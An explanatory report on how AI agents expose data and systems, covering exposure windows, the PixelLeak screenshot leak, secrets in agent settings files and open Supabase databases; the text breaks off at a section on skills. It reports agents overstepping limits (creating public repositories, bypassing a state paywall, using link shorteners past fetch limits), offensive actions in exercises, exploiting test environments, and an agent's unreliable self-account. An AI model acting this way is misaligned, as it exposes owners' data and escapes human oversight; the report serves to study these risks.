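# Security Settings Changed by AI Agents and the Exposure That Cannot Be Undone

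## What is an exposure window, and why does restoring the setting not undo it?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by running commands and changing files or settings. Companies use agents to write software, run databases and manage cloud servers, which often involves changing the settings that control access. For example, if a program can't connect to its database, an agent may open the database to the whole internet to check whether an access restriction is blocking the connection. One command makes the change and another reverses it, but anyone in the world could connect in between. That interval is a simple example of an exposure window, the time from when a system, file or secret becomes reachable by outsiders until that access stops working.

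Security writers use a similar phrase for the period in which a software flaw puts a system at risk, as in *The Window of Exposure*, an article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors. The software behind an agent's exposure window may have no flaw and admit strangers only because its settings allow it.

### Four changes that let outsiders in

The first change is opening a network port. A computer receives traffic through numbered ports. Different services use different ports, and a firewall controls which outside addresses can reach each one. Opening a port means adding a firewall rule that can admit one office or every address on the internet. Deleting the rule closes the port again.

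An agent can also make stored files public. Files in cloud storage are kept in named containers called buckets, and if a bucket is public, people can get its files without logging in. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a large cloud provider, new buckets start out private, and since April 2023 a feature that blocks public access has also been on by default, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*. To make a new bucket public, an agent must therefore lift the block and grant access to everyone. Restoring the block is enough to close the bucket again, because the block overrides the permissions beneath it, as AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* explains. An agent can also expose a code repository, where a team keeps its software and earlier versions of it. On the hosting service GitHub, making a repository public lets anyone read the code and the logs of automated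 runs, and make a fork, which is a copy under their own account. Switching the repository back to private hides the original, but GitHub's *Setting repository visibility* warns that the forks stay public.

Authentication checks that a person or program connecting to a system is who it claims to be. Disabling it lets anyone who can reach the system use it until somebody turns authentication back on. Row-level security is a set of database rules that decide which rows each user may read or change. Some web applications let visitors' browsers query the database directly and rely on these rules to separate customers' data. With the rules off, one customer may be able to read everybody's records, even though the login page still works.

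The remaining change is publishing a secret, meaning a password, API key, token or private key that grants access to whoever holds it. (An API key is a string of characters that a program presents to an online service, much as a person presents a password.) An agent might write an API key into a source file and upload the file to a public repository. Anyone who has read the key can still use it after the line is deleted. Revocation makes the key stop working for everyone, and rotation also issues a new one so that the owner's own programs can keep running.

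### From opening to revocation

An exposure window can contain five events. It starts with the opening. Discovery is when an outsider first finds what is exposed, often with a scanner, a program that automatically searches many addresses, repositories or files for exposed material. Abuse is when someone uses an exposed secret or system they have no right to use. Restoration returns the setting to its old value or takes the published file down. If a secret is involved, revocation comes last.

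Only the opening of an exposure window is certain. Outsiders may never discover the exposure, and if they do, the owner may see no trace of it. Researchers therefore use decoys such as honeypots, which are systems put online to record who contacts them and when, and canary tokens, which are fake secrets that raise an alert when someone tries to use them. Pack (2024), in *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?*, placed canary tokens on GitHub and in the source of a shop's website. Someone tried the website key after three days, but Pack points out that a crawler could have collected it much earlier. The time of discovery is therefore unknown, even though the alert recorded the first use.

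Closing an open port or restoring a missing login check normally ends the exposure window, because outsiders have no other way in. But removing a published secret from a file does not end it, because anyone who has the secret can still use it. Git, the version-control system that GitHub is built on, keeps earlier versions, so a deleted password remains in the history. It may also survive in other people's copies, cached pages and proposed changes that refer to it. The Turing Way's *What do you do if you inadvertently expose sensitive data on GitHub?*, a guide for researchers, adds that deleting the repository does not fix the problem. GitHub's instructions, *Removing sensitive data from a repository*, put revoking or rotating the secret first and say that this may be enough, because cleaning the history may not be worth the trouble once the secret no longer works.

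Making exposed repositories private again left their keys usable in an experiment by Codatus, a company developing a paid tool that watches repository settings. For *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026), the company put a live AWS key in each of 75 throwaway repositories, made them public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours, and then hid them again. Outsiders used the keys 139 times, including 38 times after the repository was private again. Nearly all 139 uses only checked that a key still worked, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much damage to expect.

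The same gap between restoration and revocation appeared at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency responsible for civilian cyber defence, though a human contractor caused that exposure. The contractor's public GitHub repository held administrative keys to three government cloud accounts. The repository went offline soon after outsiders notified the agency in May 2026, but the keys kept working for another 48 hours, according to Philippe Caturegli, a security consultant who had checked them and spoke to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). The start of the window also needs to be dated carefully. The repository dated from November 2025, but some of the most sensitive secrets were added only in late April 2026, according to a correction to KrebsOnSecurity's *Lawmakers Demand Answers as CISA Tries to Contain Data Leak* (2026), so they had been public for weeks rather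 than six months. Even a long window does not prove abuse, and CISA's investigation found no misuse of the credentials outside the agency, according to a summary by the security vendor Aviatrix.

Some providers limit the damage before the owner acts by quarantining a key they have seen exposed, which means automatically restricting it without fully revoking it. In Codatus's experiment, AWS quarantined the keys some hours after they became public, removing their more dangerous permissions. The owner still has to delete or rotate the key, as AWS instructs in the notice reproduced in *Intentionally leaking AWS keys* (2021).

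### Two meanings of "reversible"

An engineer who calls opening a port reversible usually means that the setting can be changed back. A customer whose records were behind that port cares whether the effects of opening it can be undone. In ordinary computing, restoring a setting often does undo its effects, so the two are easy to confuse.

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that must change course in the middle of a task, has a formal definition that helps here. An action $a$ is reversible if there is an inverse action $a^{-1}$ such that

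$$exec(a^{-1}) \circ exec(a) \equiv id,$$

which means that carrying out $a$ and then $a^{-1}$ amounts to no change in the world outside the agent. If that world contains only the firewall's list of rules, deleting a rule is a perfect inverse of adding it. If it also contains the disks of strangers who connected in the meantime, the owner has no command that serves as an inverse. The formula places the second action directly after the first. An exposure window is the time between them, when other people can act too.

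In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exactly restoring anything an agent changes. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. No outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A firewall rule can easily meet the first two conditions and fail the third without anyone noticing. On their five-step scale, changes to access or credentials are "hard to recover" and disclosure is "irreversible", one step worse. A storage bucket left public by mistake moves from the first class to the second when a stranger first downloads from it. Their experiments, on files, databases, code history and browser drafts, excluded outside observers by design, so the third condition is supported by reasoning, not measurement.

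Changing a setting back may not restore everything that changed with it. If an agent makes a private GitHub repository public and then private again, GitHub erases the repository's stars and its list of watchers at each change. Making the repository public also disables its push rulesets, which restrict what people may upload.

The undo features of agent software do not reverse the exposure. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, note that a rollback can restore a repository while a message the agent sent stays public. They found recovery clearly described in only 2 of 63 public papers and documents about agent systems, though a product may have controls that its documents leave out. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, distinguishes restoring an agent's stored facts from undoing an effect outside the agent, such as a payment, and finds that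 undoing outside effects is even rarer.

### What outlasts the window

Outsiders can copy information, set up access for later, or use up the owner's resources. The effects of each can remain even after the setting is fully restored, but the owner can do more about some than others.

Copied information is the hardest case, because the owner cannot know how many copies exist or who has them. If the copied information includes a secret, such as a password or key, it can also expose whatever that secret gives access to. Rudgers (2026), in *How an Exposed AWS Access Key Can Lead to Full Account Takeover*, describes attackers who found AWS keys in a public bucket and gained full control of the account. Closing the bucket after they had read the keys would not have taken the keys away from them.

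Planted access is a way back in that an intruder creates while the first one still works, such as a new account, a second key, or a hidden change to a program. In the CISA case, Caturegli pointed to the agency's internal store of software packages, whose passwords were also in the repository. An intruder could have altered a package there, and every later build that used the package would have included the alteration. Revoking the leaked password would not remove it. The owner can remove planted access only after finding it.

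Spent resources are mostly computing time. An intruder with a cloud key can rent machines on the owner's account, and nobody can recover the hours those machines ran. The owner sometimes gets the money back. AWS says in its notice that it may grant concessions for unauthorised use, at its sole discretion, and that a customer who ignores its instructions can lose that chance. *Revisable by Design* calls such actions compensable, meaning that they can't be exactly reversed but a further action leaves things in an acceptable state.

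### One afternoon, minute by minute

Suppose a small online shop asks an agent to find out why a sales report will not load. The example is invented.

At 14:00 the agent suspects a blocked connection, so it opens the database's port to every address on the internet and turns off the login check for a test. Nobody outside has noticed yet, so if the agent restored both settings now, the shop would be no worse off than it was at 13:59.

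At 14:08 a stranger's scanner finds the database. At this stage, called discovery, closing the port would still protect every record. However, the stranger would know that the shop keeps a database at that address and might look again later.

At 14:20 the stranger copies the customer table, along with a table of settings that holds the API key for the shop's email service. Closing the port now can only prevent further copying. The shop can't make the customers' names and addresses private again, but it can still prevent misuse of the key by revoking it before anyone uses it.

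At 14:24 the stranger creates a new database account. The shop could delete it with one command if anyone knew it was there.

At 14:30 the report loads. The agent closes the port, turns the login check back on and truthfully tells the shop that both settings are restored. The database's exposure window lasted 30 minutes, but the email key's window is still open. The stranger's account also remains in the database, though the stranger can't use it until somebody opens the port again.

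At 15:10 the stranger starts sending bulk mail through the shop's email service. The abuse of the key begins 40 minutes after restoration.

At 17:00 the email provider complains and the shop revokes the key. That window lasted three hours, six times as long as the one the agent would have reported. Nobody can unsend the messages, and the shop still owes the bill unless the provider waives it.

Restoring the settings would have protected all the data only before 14:20, and the settings don't record that deadline. In a real case it could be earlier or later; when Pack left keys on GitHub, outsiders tried them within minutes. The two settings would have looked the same at 14:30 even if no stranger had connected. To tell whether one had, the shop needs records of who connected and what they did.

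### Lost data and lost secrecy

If the agent had deleted the customer table at 14:00 instead, the shop would have restored the previous night's backup and re-entered the morning's orders. When Waghmare and Sufi restored whole files from saved copies, the original contents came back every time, but the restoration also erased any later work. The owner can still inspect the restored file and see what is missing.

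A backup can replace data the owner has lost, but it has no effect on a copy that disclosure has put in someone else's hands. Earlier guides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could define recovery from altered data as a rollback to a time before the change. The institute's *Data Confidentiality* (Fisher, Craft and colleagues, 2024) finds no such process for lost confidentiality, because no method guarantees the return of every copy. The owner can only reduce the financial and reputational consequences and work to prevent the next breach.

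Revoking a published secret, such as a key, before anyone uses it comes closest to undoing an exposure. Anyone who copied the key still has it, but it no longer opens anything because the service that issued it has stopped accepting it. This doesn't work for a home address or a medical record, which no issuer can cancel.

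## How do AI agents come to expose data and systems?

In the invented shop, the agent opened the database so that a sales report would load. PixelLeak, a real case that came to light in September 2026, also began with a harmless request, when developers asked their agents for screenshots.

### PixelLeak

Software teams usually review a change before they adopt it. On GitHub, the developer submits the change as a pull request, a page where colleagues can read the new code and comment on it. If the change affects what users see, the reviewers may also want screenshots from before and after. A developer can have a coding agent edit the program, take the screenshots and open the pull request.

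Coding agents get stuck when they need to add an image to a pull request. A person can drag the image in using a web browser, but agents work from a command line, and GitHub offers no command for attaching images. Argos' *Media Sharing*, the listing for a tool that fills this gap, confirms that GitHub has no public programming interface for such attachments.

Many agents got around the problem by putting the pictures in a public repository, according to Glow's *PixelLeak*, published on 29 September 2026. Glow found that developers at over 300 organisations had published more than 13,000 internal images in more than 900 public GitHub repositories. The organisations included one of the world's largest technology companies, a leading AI laboratory and a Fortune 500 travel company, as well as others in healthcare, finance, government and AI security.

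At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent did so, then put screenshots showing billing records for a utility company in a new public repository under the developer's personal GitHub account. The manufacturer's security team missed the leak because the agent ran on the developer's laptop and the repository was outside the manufacturer's GitHub accounts. The screenshots were still public when Glow contacted the manufacturer.

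In 93% of the cases, Glow found images in a repository that an employee had created under their own username. A company that checks only its own repositories will not find a picture in a personal account, so it can't end the exposure. The employee also keeps the account after changing jobs.

At about a third of the affected organisations, developers were using gitshot, a small open-source program for publishing review screenshots. In several large organisations, an agent found the tool and used it to get past the upload problem. Gitshot files its images under a standard label, so anyone who knows the label can download them. Glow found more than 100 public accounts leaking internal work through the tool, including those of four employees at one payments company. At a financial services firm, the pictures showed the internal console for treasury and settlement and a withdrawal screen for a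 named institutional client. Two screen recordings showed the console the firm uses to move money.

The most complete leak was at a software vendor. In early July, agents working for several of its engineers began publishing review screenshots openly. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill to use on every development ticket. A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent can load when a similar task comes up, so an agent could now publish a picture without first running into the upload problem. The agents uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with summaries of features that were weeks or months from release. If the first images were still online when Glow began notifying organisations on 9 September, they had been public for about two months.

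Glow sells security products, so it gains customers when companies worry about what agents do on employees' laptops. It did not name the organisations, which makes its figures hard for others to check. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) repeats the figures but adds no separate count. Strangers could have opened the 13,000 images, but nobody knows how many strangers did.

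### The agent's reasoning in a test

Glow's researchers then reproduced the behaviour on a private repository that held a new version of Minesweeper. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 5. The task was to change the colour of the game's header and show that the result looked acceptable.

The agent again created a public repository for two screenshots, and Glow published part of its written reasoning. The agent correctly noted that GitHub fetches the pictures in a pull request without logging in, so a picture stored in a private repository appears broken to reviewers. It also took it as a requirement that the game's repository contain only the game's one page. It concluded that the only way to meet this requirement and still show reviewers the pictures was to host them elsewhere, "so I created a new public repo".

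In the passage, the agent never considers who else could see the pictures. It was also wrong to treat public hosting as the only option. The agent could have asked the developer to drag the two pictures into the browser, which takes a few seconds. It could also have described the new header in words, which, according to Argos, is what agents do when they can't attach a picture.

Glow says this reasoning is typical of the agents at many of the affected organisations. A single published test can show that an agent can do this without being asked, but not how often it happens. The passage is also in the past tense, so it may be justifying the new repository after the fact rather than recording how the agent came to create it.

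### How finishing a task widens access

PixelLeak and the invented shop follow the same steps:

1. A person gives an agent a task with a result that the person can see, such as a report that loads or a picture that appears.
2. Something blocks the agent.
3. The agent tries other routes until one produces the result.
4. That route also lets outsiders in.
5. The person sees the result and has no reason to look further.

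The obstacle in step 2 can be a missing feature rather than a security measure. GitHub's lack of an upload command got in the agents' way, but the repository's private setting was what protected the data. The agents left that setting unchanged and copied the information to a place where it did not apply. An owner who inspected the repository afterwards would find it still private, with no setting to restore. In the shop, the agent removed the protection itself, so comparing the old and new settings would at least show the change.

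Public access is a likely solution for an agent to find in step 3 because it removes many possible causes of failure at once. A private resource can refuse a connection because a password is wrong, an address is missing from an allowlist, or a program has not logged in. Finding the cause may take an hour. If the agent opens the resource to everyone, the task succeeds without a diagnosis.

The agent also usually has the permissions it needs to expose data or systems. An agent on a developer's laptop typically works through the developer's own accounts. GitHub lets developers create public repositories in those accounts, so an agent using them can do the same.

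A person could catch the mistake at step 5, but a reviewer who already has access sees the same image whether it is public or private. Only an outsider would notice a difference, and no outsider takes part in the review. Automatic checks can miss the mistake too. Many companies scan their code for passwords and keys, but Glow warns that these scanners read text and not the contents of images.

PixelLeak may be more GitHub's failure than the agents', since a proper upload command would have given them no reason to look for another route. Adding that command would still leave many other missing features in software for agents to work around. Human developers also post things in the wrong place when the right place is inconvenient, but their workarounds rarely spread as this one did. One developer's shortcut might stay with that developer for years, whereas over a dozen agents at the software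 vendor had written this one down as standard practice within a week.

### When an agent meets a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which its Claude models mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It reached data that an organisation had put behind a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around a limit on which addresses a web-fetching tool could open.

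In the remaining category, an agent submitted a sensitive form on a real website. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports, for example, that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal effect on the outside world.

In these cases, Claude accessed other organisations' systems, whereas the agents in PixelLeak let other people see their own organisation's data. In all of the cases, including PixelLeak, there was a point where the agent could have stopped and asked.

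A case from the US state of Georgia shows how easily an AI agent may get around an access restriction. Curi and Isenstadt (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* that Claude was collecting public data for an internal statistics project at Anthropic. Some of the data was on a dashboard that the state normally charges for. "Without being asked to, the model requested a token to query a dashboard," Anthropic said in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026). The request succeeded because an old version of the state agency's website issued these tokens to visitors.

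Claude retrieved total vote counts, and Anthropic says it did not open any individual voter's record or change anything. The phrase "voter data" in the headline suggests something worse. Still, the fact that the website issued a token did not mean that the state had agreed to give the data away. A developer's account can likewise create a public repository for customer records that the employer would never agree to publish. In both situations, the agent could find out whether the software would allow the step by trying it, but would have had to ask whether the owner would allow it.

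An agent can expose data and systems without having an aim of its own. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed several more serious incidents, in which Claude models had taken offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they were given, never tried to hide evidence and in some cases tried to end the task. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. PixelLeak, however, happened in ordinary use, during a task that involved a screenshot and no offensive action.

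An agent can recognise that its next step could do harm and still take it. Anthropic tested this by editing the transcript of an incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but took offensive actions anyway. This was a cybersecurity exercise in which the instructions pushed towards attack, so the result may not carry over to a developer's pull request.

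Testing may itself reward models for persisting when they are blocked, since a model that gives up scores badly on a test of whether it can gain access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search of transcripts from recent internal evaluations, which found that models had exploited various mistakes in how the test environments were set up. None of this compromised a system outside those environments.

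Working around restrictions makes up a small share of what a model does. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's automated monitoring flagged circumvention of a restriction in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions and unauthorised data transfer in fewer than 1 in 500,000. A completion is one output from the model, and a long task can involve many, so the share of tasks affected could be much higher. These figures also leave out anything the monitoring failed to detect. It might not flag a new repository that holds two pictures of a Minesweeper header, even though the same step with a utility company's bills would leak them.

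### Secrets in an agent's files and transcripts

An agent can contribute to a leak without bypassing any security controls. Claude Code asks the developer for permission before it runs certain commands. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves the approved command in a settings file in the project's folder. If the command contains a password, the file does too, and anyone can read it once the developer uploads the folder to a public repository.

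InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro found 1,122 secrets in these files in public repositories. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) cites an explanation from the news site The Hacker News that developers had typed the secrets into commands they then approved.

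Even security specialists make this mistake. One, writing at ironPeak, had been approving commands after glancing at each for half a second, and later noticed the settings file in a repository. It held database passwords and API keys, "sitting right there in my git history for anyone to find." The writer attributes the mistake to developers not knowing that these folders can contain secrets, and to tools that don't always warn them. The permission prompts were meant to give the writer control over what the agent did, but they didn't cover what the program saved afterwards.

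*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes another leak, which happened during a routine code review. An AI coding assistant could not find its configuration file, so it instead collected all the computer's environment variables, which are named values that any program on the machine can look up. Developers often keep passwords in these variables, and the assistant leaked live passwords. It had also repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. The leaked material included passwords for production systems, which a company's customers and staff use, and tokens for human resources.

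As in PixelLeak, the agent was blocked and chose a route far broader than the task required. It needed one file's settings and took everything. However, this first widened what the agent itself could see. Whatever an agent reads becomes part of its session, so the danger to the owner depends on where the session record goes. Some of these records end up in public. Apiiro found a further 1,160 secrets outside the approvals files, including some in agent chat transcripts that developers had stored in repositories.

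The headline of Udinmwen's article comes from the assistant's own admission. The admission alone is weak evidence, because a model can give a fluent but mistaken account of what it did. A log of the commands it ran would be better evidence.

An agent may also come across secrets that nobody meant it to have. Knostic, a security vendor, suspects that Claude Code uses a common software library that automatically loads a project's environment file, where developers keep keys and passwords. If so, the agent can access those secrets before it runs any commands. Knostic also describes a customer whose agent in Cursor, a coding tool, tried to upload an unrelated file containing an API key from the customer's computer to the cloud.

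### Who opened the door?

The agent's part in these events varies, although people describe them all as leaks by AI agents. At the manufacturer and in Glow's test, the agent acted without being asked. The developer wanted to see a screen and had not mentioned a public repository.

Sometimes a person asks for the exposure without realising it. If the shop's owner had written "open up the database so I can check it from home", the agent that opened it to the whole internet would have been following a careless instruction. Allowing only the owner's IP address might have been better, but the instruction didn't specify that. A developer who installs gitshot and tells an agent to use it is in a similar position. Glow's figures probably include some of these developers, since it counted organisations where developers ran the tool and reports only that "several" had agents that found it on their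 own.

The software vendor's skill falls somewhere between improvisation and human instruction. The first agents to publish screenshots there were improvising. An agent that loaded the skill a week later was following written instructions, but other agents had written them, and perhaps no engineer had read them.

An agent can also cause an exposure by recommending a change that a person then makes. Suppose a developer asks why a website can't display the pictures in a private bucket. The agent answers that the bucket needs to be public, which is true in the sense that the pictures would then appear. The developer changes the setting by hand. The cloud provider's log will show only the developer's change, so an investigator would have to find the conversation to learn that the agent suggested it.

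Approval prompts make the categories harder to apply. When an agent proposes a command and a person allows it after half a second, the person has authorised the change and the agent has carried it out, but it is less clear whether the person made a decision.

The distinction doesn't affect the exposure window, since a stranger can download files from a public bucket no matter who made it public. But it does affect which cases outsiders hear about. Glow and Apiiro could find leaks by searching GitHub, and some of the material carried marks of its origin, such as gitshot's label or the name of Claude Code's settings file. An open port has no such mark, so someone who scans the internet can tell that a database accepts connections from anywhere, but not whether an agent opened it, an engineer opened it on an agent's advice, or an administrator forgot about it years ago. The owner's logs might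 show which of these happened, but owners seldom publish them.

Cyera, which sells data security software, collected 188 cases in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The total is not a count of exposures, because it includes other damage, such as harm to production systems. Public evidence probably overrepresents leaks that outsiders can search for, such as screenshots and settings files on GitHub, compared with firewall rules and login checks that an agent changed on a private server.

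## How often does AI-assisted work leave secrets or databases exposed?

The available figures on exposures cover public code on GitHub, websites with readable databases, and published add-ons for agents.

### Secrets in public code

GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, scans public GitHub commits (saved sets of changes to a project) for passwords, keys and similar strings. It found 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, according to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). That was 34% more than in 2024, the largest annual rise it has recorded. But developers also made 43% more public commits, 1.94 billion in all, so the number of new secrets per commit fell slightly.

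To find out whether AI-assisted code leaks more secrets, GitGuardian counted a commit as AI-assisted if an AI tool submitted it from its own GitHub account, or if a person's commit had an extra line with an AI tool's email address, naming the tool as co-author. The figures for Claude Code rely on the co-author line. GitGuardian takes this line to mean that a person made the final decision to commit, but an agent can also run the commit command from a person's account. The line also doesn't show whether anyone read the change before it was committed.

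GitGuardian reports that 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code in 2025 contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. But 28.65 million secrets divided by 1.94 billion commits is also 1.5%, so these figures seem to be secrets per hundred commits. In that case, a single commit with ten passwords counts ten times.

The 3.2% is also hard to reconcile with GitGuardian's monthly figures, which peak in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, or 3.1%. A yearly average can't exceed the highest month. December had roughly a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits and only 13 secrets per 1,000, which should pull the average well below the peak. Claude Code's commits did leak more than others over the year, but probably not quite twice as much.

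The gap had also closed by December, when Claude Code's rate matched the rate for human commits, down from about 2.4 times that rate in August. GitGuardian notes that Anthropic released a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September, and suggests that either the models or the way people worked with them had improved. But it also reports that the rate had been falling since August, so the new model can explain only part of the drop. The users probably changed too, since Claude Code's monthly commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December.

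### Other explanations for the gap

The simplest alternative explanation is that Claude Code's commits were longer, which left more room for a secret. From April onwards, they had about twice as many lines as human ones. With twice the lines and 2.4 times the secrets, Claude Code leaked only about 1.2 times as much per line in August. GitGuardian's report is inconsistent about whether the lengths converged along with the leak rates. It says in one place that they had evened out by the end of the year and in another that Claude Code's commits remained larger.

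Inexperience could also contribute. The number of active developers on GitHub grew by a third in 2025, to nearly 22.8 million, and GitHub reports that 80% of new developers use its Copilot assistant in their first week. Beginners may not know that a key doesn't belong in the code. If they also use Claude Code more than experienced developers do, commits made with it would leak more secrets even if the agent were no more likely than a person to expose one. GitGuardian compared all commits made with the agent to all commits made without it. Comparing the same developers' work with and without the agent would separate the agent's effect from that of inexperience.

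The projects may also differ, because an app that uses AI often connects to several outside services, each with its own key. GitGuardian found 1.28 million leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. It also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools, and 2,117 of those secrets still worked. Popular setup guides for the protocol include instructions to put keys directly into these files, so a person who follows one by hand leaks the same key as an agent would.

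Another bias makes the gap between AI-assisted and human leak rates look smaller than it is. GitGuardian counts a commit as human if the developer deletes the AI co-author line or uses a tool that doesn't add one, so some AI-assisted leaks raise the human rate.

In its summary, GitGuardian warns against blaming the tool alone, because developers decide what to accept and upload. That is fair for developers who read each change, but less so for those who let an agent commit and upload by itself.

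A count of secrets is also a poor measure of harm, because a leaked key to an empty test account counts as much as one that exposes a company's data. In January 2026 the AI assistant OpenClaw, formerly Moltbot, became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. A few days later GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in its users' public workspaces. One gave access to all of a healthcare company's internal documentation, and another gave full control of a financial startup's server cluster.

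### How an app can work while its database is open

Missing access rules can expose a database even if no secret leaks. Many of the known cases involve Supabase, which gives apps a database they can query over the internet. *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) reports that AI agents create 60% of Supabase's new databases.

Suppose someone asks an agent to build a shop where customers can log in and see their orders. The example is invented.

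1. The agent creates a table of orders, in which each row names a customer.
2. It writes a web page that runs in the customer's browser. The page's code includes the database's address and a public key, which the browser needs in order to send requests.
3. A customer called Ana logs in. Her page requests the orders that belong to Ana, and the database returns them.
4. The shop's owner tests the app with two accounts. Ana sees her orders, Ben sees his, and there are no error messages.

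The test can't show whether the database would withhold Ben's orders from Ana, because Ana's page never requests them. Row-level security would make the database check every request against a rule, such as "customers may read only their own orders". Without it, only the wording of the page's request keeps one customer from seeing another's orders, and outsiders can send their own requests.

| Request | Row-level security set up correctly | Row-level security missing |
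|---|---|---|
| Ana's page requests Ana's orders | Ana's orders | Ana's orders |
| A stranger requests all orders | Nothing | Everyone's orders |

The owner's test covers only the first request, for which the results are identical.

Adding the protection can make the app look broken. If the agent turns on row-level security but writes no rules, the database returns no rows and Ana's page is blank. The agent can fix the page immediately by turning the protection off again, or by adding a rule that lets everyone read everything, in which case the setting still shows as on. An agent that judges its work by whether the page loads could easily stop at either fix.

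Supabase designed its public key to be sent to every visitor's browser, so finding it in a page's code is not a leak. Supabase's *Aikido*, a listing for a security scanner, explains that protecting the data depends on correct row-level security. Replacing the public key would not help, because the page would have to send the new one to every visitor too. Supabase also issues secret keys that bypass row-level security, and publishing one of those is a leak.

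Some surveys blur the difference between a visible public key and exposed data. Symbiotic Security's *We scanned 1 072 vibe coded apps* examined apps that people had built largely by describing them to an AI. It lists a visible public key as a high-severity flaw on 308 sites, but only 34 sites, about 3% of those scanned, had readable columns of sensitive personal data such as email addresses or hashed passwords. On 14 sites a stranger could also add rows, for example to create fake orders.

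### Surveys of open databases

The largest survey is *Everything Everywhere: Systemic Data Exposure in Supabase Apps*, which the security company UpGuard published on 23 September 2026. *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу* (Antipov, 2026) describes the method. UpGuard collected about 300,000 domains that showed signs of using Supabase, then used the public key from each site's code to check whether its database would return a table with a common name. It found 16,326 databases with readable tables.

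That is about one database for every 18 domains, or 5%. The percentage is only a rough guide because several domains can share a database, and a check that starts from one common table name will miss some databases whose open tables have other names.

UpGuard mostly looked at the tables' structure and did not download all their contents. In more than half of the databases, the field names suggested personal information. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a vendor's page, puts the number at 9,104 and states that these databases "held personal data". The true number could be lower, because a field called "email" may contain only test entries.

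UpGuard confirmed several cases by looking at actual records. A service for creators of adult content exposed data on 65,467 users, including names, birth dates, identity document details and payment details, along with more than 100,000 private messages. A parking service exposed the details of over 100,000 customers, including number plates and visit histories. A company that helps people move to Canada had stored 884 passwords in plain text. UpGuard notified the owners wherever it confirmed a substantial exposure.

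*Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* (Loupia, 2026) reports that UpGuard blames apps designed by AI coding agents for the exposures. Antipov is more cautious and attributes them to configuration mistakes, including in projects that developers built with AI assistants. Neither gives the share of exposed apps that AI agents built. If agents create most new Supabase databases, they will also have created many of the exposed ones, even if they make mistakes no more often than people do.

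There is still a specific reason to suspect agents. Supabase turns on row-level security by default for tables that a person creates in its control panel, but agents often create tables through code, which can bypass that default. (Supabase has since begun to tighten its other defaults.)

A survey by Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, covers only projects from Lovable, a service that builds apps from written requests, so it avoids the problem of attribution. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Lovable-Apps* that the firm found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive, of which 34,545 used Supabase. Of those, 24,664 sent database entries to a visitor who had not logged in, and in 7,403 cases the entries included email addresses.

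The first of these numbers is 71% of the Supabase projects, but some data has to be public, such as a shop's product list. The 7,403 projects with email addresses are 21%, and some of those addresses may be contact details the owners meant to publish. Others were clearly not meant to be public. One forum exposed more than 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages.

An earlier figure for Lovable is lower, at about 10%. Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of software flaws, quotes a social media post saying that a researcher scanned 1,645 Lovable apps in 2025 and found readable databases in 170. The supplier disputes that this was a flaw in Lovable, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. But a customer who can't program has little chance of noticing a missing database rule.

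*AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026) reports that the founder of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, wrote none of its code and relied entirely on AI. The security firm Wiz found that anyone could read and change the site's Supabase database, which contained 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses. A stranger could have posted as any agent on the network.

The same article reports that the security firm RedAccess found about 380,000 public apps and files on AI-assisted building platforms, and that about 5,000 of them (1.3%) contained sensitive company information. The percentages in all these surveys depend heavily on what the researchers count as exposed. The loosest standard counts any system that outsiders can reach. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports a 63% rise over nine months in AI-related infrastructure exposed on the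 internet, but being reachable isn't necessarily a security failure, since a public chatbot has to be reachable to work.

### Secrets that skills print

AI agents can load skills, which may contain programs as well as written instructions and which developers share through online marketplaces. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many skills leak secrets. The study randomly sampled 17,022 (10%) of the 170,226 skills on the marketplace SkillsMP on 12 February 2026.

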